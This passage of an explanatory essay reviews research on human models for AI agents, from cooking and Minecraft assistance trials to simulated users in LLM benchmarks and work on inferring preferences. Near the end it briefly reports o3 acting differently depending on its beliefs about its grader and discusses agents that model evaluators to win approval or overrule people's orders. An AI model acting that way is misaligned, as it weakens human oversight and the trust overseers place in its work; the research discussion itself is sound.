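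Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one agent throughout. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It was better in three kitchens and about as good as the best alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

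The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted. They learned, for example, to step aside for an agent that always took the same route. The imitation program did not adapt, so an agent trained with it could not learn to make use of people's adaptation.

The trial did not show whether the agent benefited from human data or just from a less predictable partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because population-based training should also make an agent more robust but had not helped. They suggested testing this explanation by training one agent on many different kitchens.

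### Training partners without human data

Later work made the second explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a set of self-play agents from different random starting points and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to play well with all of them. When paired with real people, this agent scored higher than one trained with an imitation of human play.

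But all of those practice partners were trained to get the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made it worthless. The paper proposes training agents with partners that have hidden preferences. This requires no recordings of people, but it does require an assumption about how people differ, and that assumption is a simple human model.

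Another approach is to train partners that follow different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around the kitchen. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, the agent trained this way, scored significantly more than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. This is weak evidence that CoMeDi was better than an expert, because it comes from one kitchen with p = 0.045, but it shows that an agent can reach a similar level without human data.

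Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, came close to running the experiment Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agents practised with a single partner across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens and outperformed other methods when playing with real people. *CooT* (2025) instead trained an agent to adapt to a new partner during play, using their recent interactions. In its human study, participants played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

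These results show that human data are not essential for cooking soup together. They may matter more when success depends on an arbitrary convention. Suppose two players win if they both say "heads" or both say "tails", and 90% of people say "heads". An agent that knows this wins 90% of the time, while one that prepares equally for every possible partner wins half the time. Practice with artificial partners would not reveal which word people prefer.

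### An agent that trusted its model too much

A human model can also make an agent perform worse. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (Shapira and Azaria, 2021) studies a game much like the narrow road. A person and an agent start at opposite ends of a road six squares long and can step aside to let the other pass. Each player earns 30 points for arriving and loses 1 point per time step. If they collide, each loses 100 points and the game ends.

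The researchers first let people play against four simple agents, then counted how often people took each action in each situation. If people took action a in n_a of the n recorded visits to a situation with k available actions, the model assumes

P(a) = (n_a + 1) / (n + k)

They put this model into an MDP and computed the policy with the highest expected score. A second kind of agent maximized a weighted sum of its own score and the human's. Each of the 446 people who completed the game played once against one agent.

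| Agent | Score predicted by the model | Actual score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a simple cautious rule | −14.4 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Maximizes its own score | 14.5 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Weights both scores equally | 12.3 | −2.4 | −4.1 |
| Weights its own score 13% and the human's 87% | 7.6 | 15.9 | 17.1 |

The agent that maximized its own score was optimal according to the model, but it did worse than a cautious rule that used no model. Collisions probably explain most of the difference. If a safe crossing earns about 22 points, an average score of −5.3 corresponds to a collision in roughly one game in five, and an average of 15.9 corresponds to roughly one in twenty.

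Shapira and Azaria suggest that people depart from the model in ways that raise their own score. An agent that gives weight to the human's score would then be better prepared for those departures. This is plausible, but Shapira and Azaria did not measure it, and there are at least two other explanations.

One explanation is that optimization exploits the model's errors. The model distinguishes situations by both players' current and previous positions, so many situations have few or no recorded visits. With three available actions, if people visited a situation twice and stepped aside both times, the formula gives stepping aside a probability of 3/5. If nobody visited it, each action gets 1/3. Some of these guesses will make a risky move look safe, and a policy that maximizes the predicted score will tend to choose such moves. The other explanation is that people may respond differently to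 the new agent than to the four simple agents in the data.

The trial therefore shows that a considerate agent did much better in this game, but not why. The trial also did not test the formula for the weight (half of one minus the correlation between the two players' past scores) in other settings.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

In the cooking and road games, the agent knew what the person was trying to do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a harder problem, called an assistance game, in which the agent has to work out the person's goal. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the agent doesn't. Each correct action by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

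The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games typically had about ten possible goals. The houses used come from a collection that people built in Minecraft, so they have regularities an agent can learn, such as walls and roofs.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a human model and train the agent to respond to it, rather than searching for the best pair of policies. Fixing the model turns the game into a POMDP. Standard reinforcement learning barely worked. Early in training, most blocks the agent placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

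AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. Its neural network has four outputs: promising actions for the agent, the expected future reward, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the human's likely next action. To choose an action, the agent repeats the following simulation many times:

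1. It picks an action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried from this point.
2. It draws a human response from the network's predictions.
3. It adds both actions to the history, giving a new history h′, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals θ: R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_A; θ).
4. It continues until it reaches a point it has not yet examined, and uses the network's estimate of future reward from there.
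5. It updates the values of all the actions that led to this point.

The actions it tries most often become the most likely choices. During training, the network learns to imitate the results of this search and to predict the goal and the human's actions. The next table compares agents working with a program that imitates people:

| | House completed | Building actions by the human model | House built by the agent |
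|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best agent from standard reinforcement learning | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

### Which human model worked best?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build the house as efficiently as possible. Three learned to imitate people from recordings of them building alone, building with a human assistant, or both. The last three used *piKL*, a method that combines these imitation models with a search for actions that earn reward. All the recordings came from five people and 18 building sessions.

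The table shows the efficient builders and the versions trained on all the recordings. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross entropy, for people building alone | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
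| Real people | – | 80% |

A cross entropy of 1.89 means the model typically gave a probability of about 15% to what the person did, while 12.23 means a probability of about five in a million. The efficient builders were thus very poor models of people, and agents trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models.

The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built much too slowly because small errors accumulated. The piKL model predicted slightly less well but built at nearly a human pace, and agents trained with it generally did best when paired with other human models. Choosing a human model by prediction accuracy alone would therefore have led to a worse choice.

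Sixteen people then tested the AssistanceZero agent trained with piKL. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an agent trained to imitate an expert assistant, and with a human expert. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation agent at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

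This is good evidence that an agent trained in an assistance game can help real people with a complex task. But people tried an agent trained with only one of the eight human models, so the comparison between models rests on simulations. The blueprint also gave everyone a clear, fixed goal, which people often lack when they ask for help.

### Testing language models with simulated users

When the agent is a language model, the human model is often another language model that plays the user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test agents that provide technical support for mobile phones. Unlike in earlier tests of this kind, the simulated user can act as well as talk, for example by switching off airplane mode, and the agent has to give it the right instructions.

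The formal model is a *decentralized POMDP*, in which several players each have their own actions and observations but share one reward. The agent can look up the customer's account and change its settings, while the user can read and operate the phone. Messages also count as actions. The reward depends on whether the phone works at the end.

To measure how much harder it is to work through a user, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate everything itself. Having to guide the user lowered the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini by 25. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the support tasks with a user. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* now lists scores of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4.

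A near-perfect score shows that an agent can work with this simulated user. When Barres and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found that the simulated user had made mistakes in 16% of the phone-support conversations, and in 6% a mistake made the task impossible. In the older tasks, where the user could only talk, 40% of the shopping conversations and 47% of the airline conversations contained mistakes. Limiting what the user could do apparently made the simulation more reliable, but that doesn't show that the simulated user behaved like a real customer.

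In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user in 165 of the shopping and airline tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the 31 simulators were too easy to work with. For example, 49% of the messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. Only 1% of the simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake.

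When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator about these differences and asked it to adjust its behavior, some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. These people were playing customers from a script, so genuine customers could differ further.

A simulated user's errors can also cancel out in the average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with people on 18 shopping tasks, chosen by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. Three tasks had each simulated success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The average was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with people in the United States. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only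 39% of the time on the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

Part of the first difference may be chance. If the true success rate is 20%, five attempts in a row will all fail about a third of the time. Chance explains the second difference less easily, because 60% is not an extreme value.

The simulated user also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a designer relying on the simulation would miss. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

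The problem also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed it somewhat.

### Training language models with simulated users

An agent trained with a simulated user can learn to rely on that user's peculiarities. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of the same small language model and varying only the simulator. They describe the user as the agent's transition function, which makes the human part of the environment again.

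One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. In the trial, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing between two agents' replies at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first agent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
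| Trained with user model based on real data vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with user model based on real data vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" means the agent before any practice with simulated users. Practice with the role-playing user raised the agent's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but had no detectable benefit for people. The same agent scored only 72.9 when tested with the simulator based on real data. This is the clearest evidence among these trials that the quality of a human model matters, because nothing else differed between the agents.

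In automated tests, using a larger language model to simulate users helped only if the model had learned from real users. Otherwise, the larger model did not produce a significantly better agent.

Role-playing users can sometimes be useful. *CollabLLM* (2025) used them to train an agent to consider the whole conversation instead of just its next reply. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. The agent and the reward differed from those of Suh and colleagues, so the two results are compatible. Simulators trained on real messages can also be poor for some purposes. The specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, including one trained on users' chatbot messages, resembled customers less than many general models did, apparently because they were bad at following the script.

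People had little time to adjust to the agents in any of these trials. Participants on the single-track road played one game, those in Minecraft built the same house a few times, and those in the writing study had a short conversation. The results therefore show how well agents respond to people's initial behaviour, but not what would happen once people had learned how an agent behaves, for example once drivers knew that a self-driving car gives way.

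### Why behaviour doesn't reveal preferences

More data can improve predictions of what people do, but it cannot by itself show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the person's way of turning preferences into behaviour, rational or not. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

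π = p(R)

Many combinations of p and R produce the same π. Suppose a person who can have tea or coffee always takes tea:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | Predicted choice | What a helpful agent should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better drink | Tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always picks the worse drink | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
| Follows a habit unrelated to preferences | Neither in particular | Tea | Either |

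All three explanations fit every observation equally well, however long the agent watches. The second seems absurd, but the physician discussed earlier did pick the worse treatment every time. The agent could discover that only because it observed whether patients recovered, and here it never observes the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that having the agent prefer the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The second explanation is the first with both the preferences and the way of choosing reversed, so its description is hardly any longer. Explanations that treat every action as perfectly rational, or every action as habit, can even be simpler than the one we would consider correct.

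The Boltzmann formula excludes the second row by assuming that people choose better options more often, but behaviour cannot confirm that assumption. Less absurd cases are harder to exclude. If someone stops their car for a doughnut after asking for a vegan restaurant, they may have changed their mind or given in to temptation, and the car should take a detour in only one of those cases. Designers could give more weight to what people say about their choices afterwards, but doing so also relies on an assumption about people.

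The cooking, road and Minecraft trials avoided this problem because the researchers told participants what to aim for. Success in those trials provides evidence that a model predicts behaviour well enough to be useful, but little evidence about whether it could infer preferences that nobody had specified.

### How much does a wrong model cost?

Designers may make reasonable assumptions about people but get some details wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

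For example, under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, if a person picks the worse of two options 1% of the time, the inferred difference in value is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If they pick it 0.01% of the time, the difference is about 9.2. A change in behaviour of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to measure, doubles the inferred difference.

Hong and colleagues also give conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Roughly, one reward function must fit the observed behaviour clearly best, and the fit must get steadily worse for reward functions further from it. Their experiments with simulated and human data support this more favourable result. When these conditions hold, improving a human model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

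A moderate error in the human model may or may not change what the agent does. If a person picks one option over another 88% of the time, designers who assume β = 1 infer that the preferred option is worth 2 more, and those who assume β = 2 infer that it is worth 1 more. Both would rank the options correctly. But if providing the better option carries a penalty of 1.5, only the agent designed with β = 1 would provide it.

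Leaving out something that people care about can be more serious. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that follows orders with one that infers preferences from past orders and may overrule the current one. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, the second agent can do better, provided its model is right. For example, if a person always prefers tea but orders coffee by mistake 20% of the time, an obedient agent brings the right drink 80% of the time, while an agent that has learned the preference brings it every time.

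Now suppose the person prefers tea on warm days and coffee on cold ones, 60% of days are warm, and 10% of orders are mistakes. The obedient agent serves the right drink 90% of the time. An agent whose model ignores the weather sees that 58% of orders are for tea (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). It concludes that the person prefers tea and that the coffee orders are mistakes, so it always serves tea and is right only 60% of the time. Further orders make it more confident in this conclusion.

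Milli and colleagues find that including irrelevant features is safer than leaving out relevant ones. Extra features make the agent slower to overrule people, and it can learn that those features don't matter. They also suggest checking how often an agent would overrule people early on, when it has little evidence about their preferences and should mostly obey. Frequent disagreement at that stage is a sign that its model is missing something.

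### The case for avoiding human models

Some researchers worry more about accurate human models than about wrong ones. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that developers of very capable AI should consider systems that model people as little as possible.

Their main argument is that human approval is a less independent check on an agent's work when the agent models people. If an agent designs a bridge without any model of what people approve of, an engineer's approval is evidence that the design is good. If the agent has a model of the engineer, it may have chosen the design because the engineer would approve, so the approval is weaker evidence, much as a student's exam result means less if the student has seen the questions.

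They also argue that mistakes could be worse with human models. An agent with a faulty goal unrelated to people might treat them as obstacles, whereas one that aims at a slightly wrong version of human values might deliberately keep people in terrible conditions. Very detailed models of people might be able to suffer, or behave like agents with their own aims.

The argument about checks has become more relevant since 2019. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3, described earlier, show that what an agent believes about its grader can determine whether it keeps a promise. But avoiding human models has also become harder, because language models learn a lot about people from the vast amount of human writing they are trained on, even if nobody builds an explicit human model.

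Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that many useful tasks are difficult to specify without reference to people. An agent can design a heat-resistant material with little knowledge of human behaviour, but it needs more to design a good school timetable. An agent that can't predict other drivers has to drive extremely cautiously. Carroll and colleagues' trial suggests that in cooperative tasks, an agent without a human model may in effect assume that people behave as it does, which is itself a poor human model.

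Developers can keep evaluation partly independent of training by using different evaluators or data for each. Suh and colleagues scored their agents with different language models in training and in later automated tests, and with real people in the final comparison. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and testing it with another. These precautions prevent an agent from learning the quirks of particular evaluators, but not from learning what evaluators in general tend to miss. For that, developers need checks that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as loading a bridge with weights before it opens.
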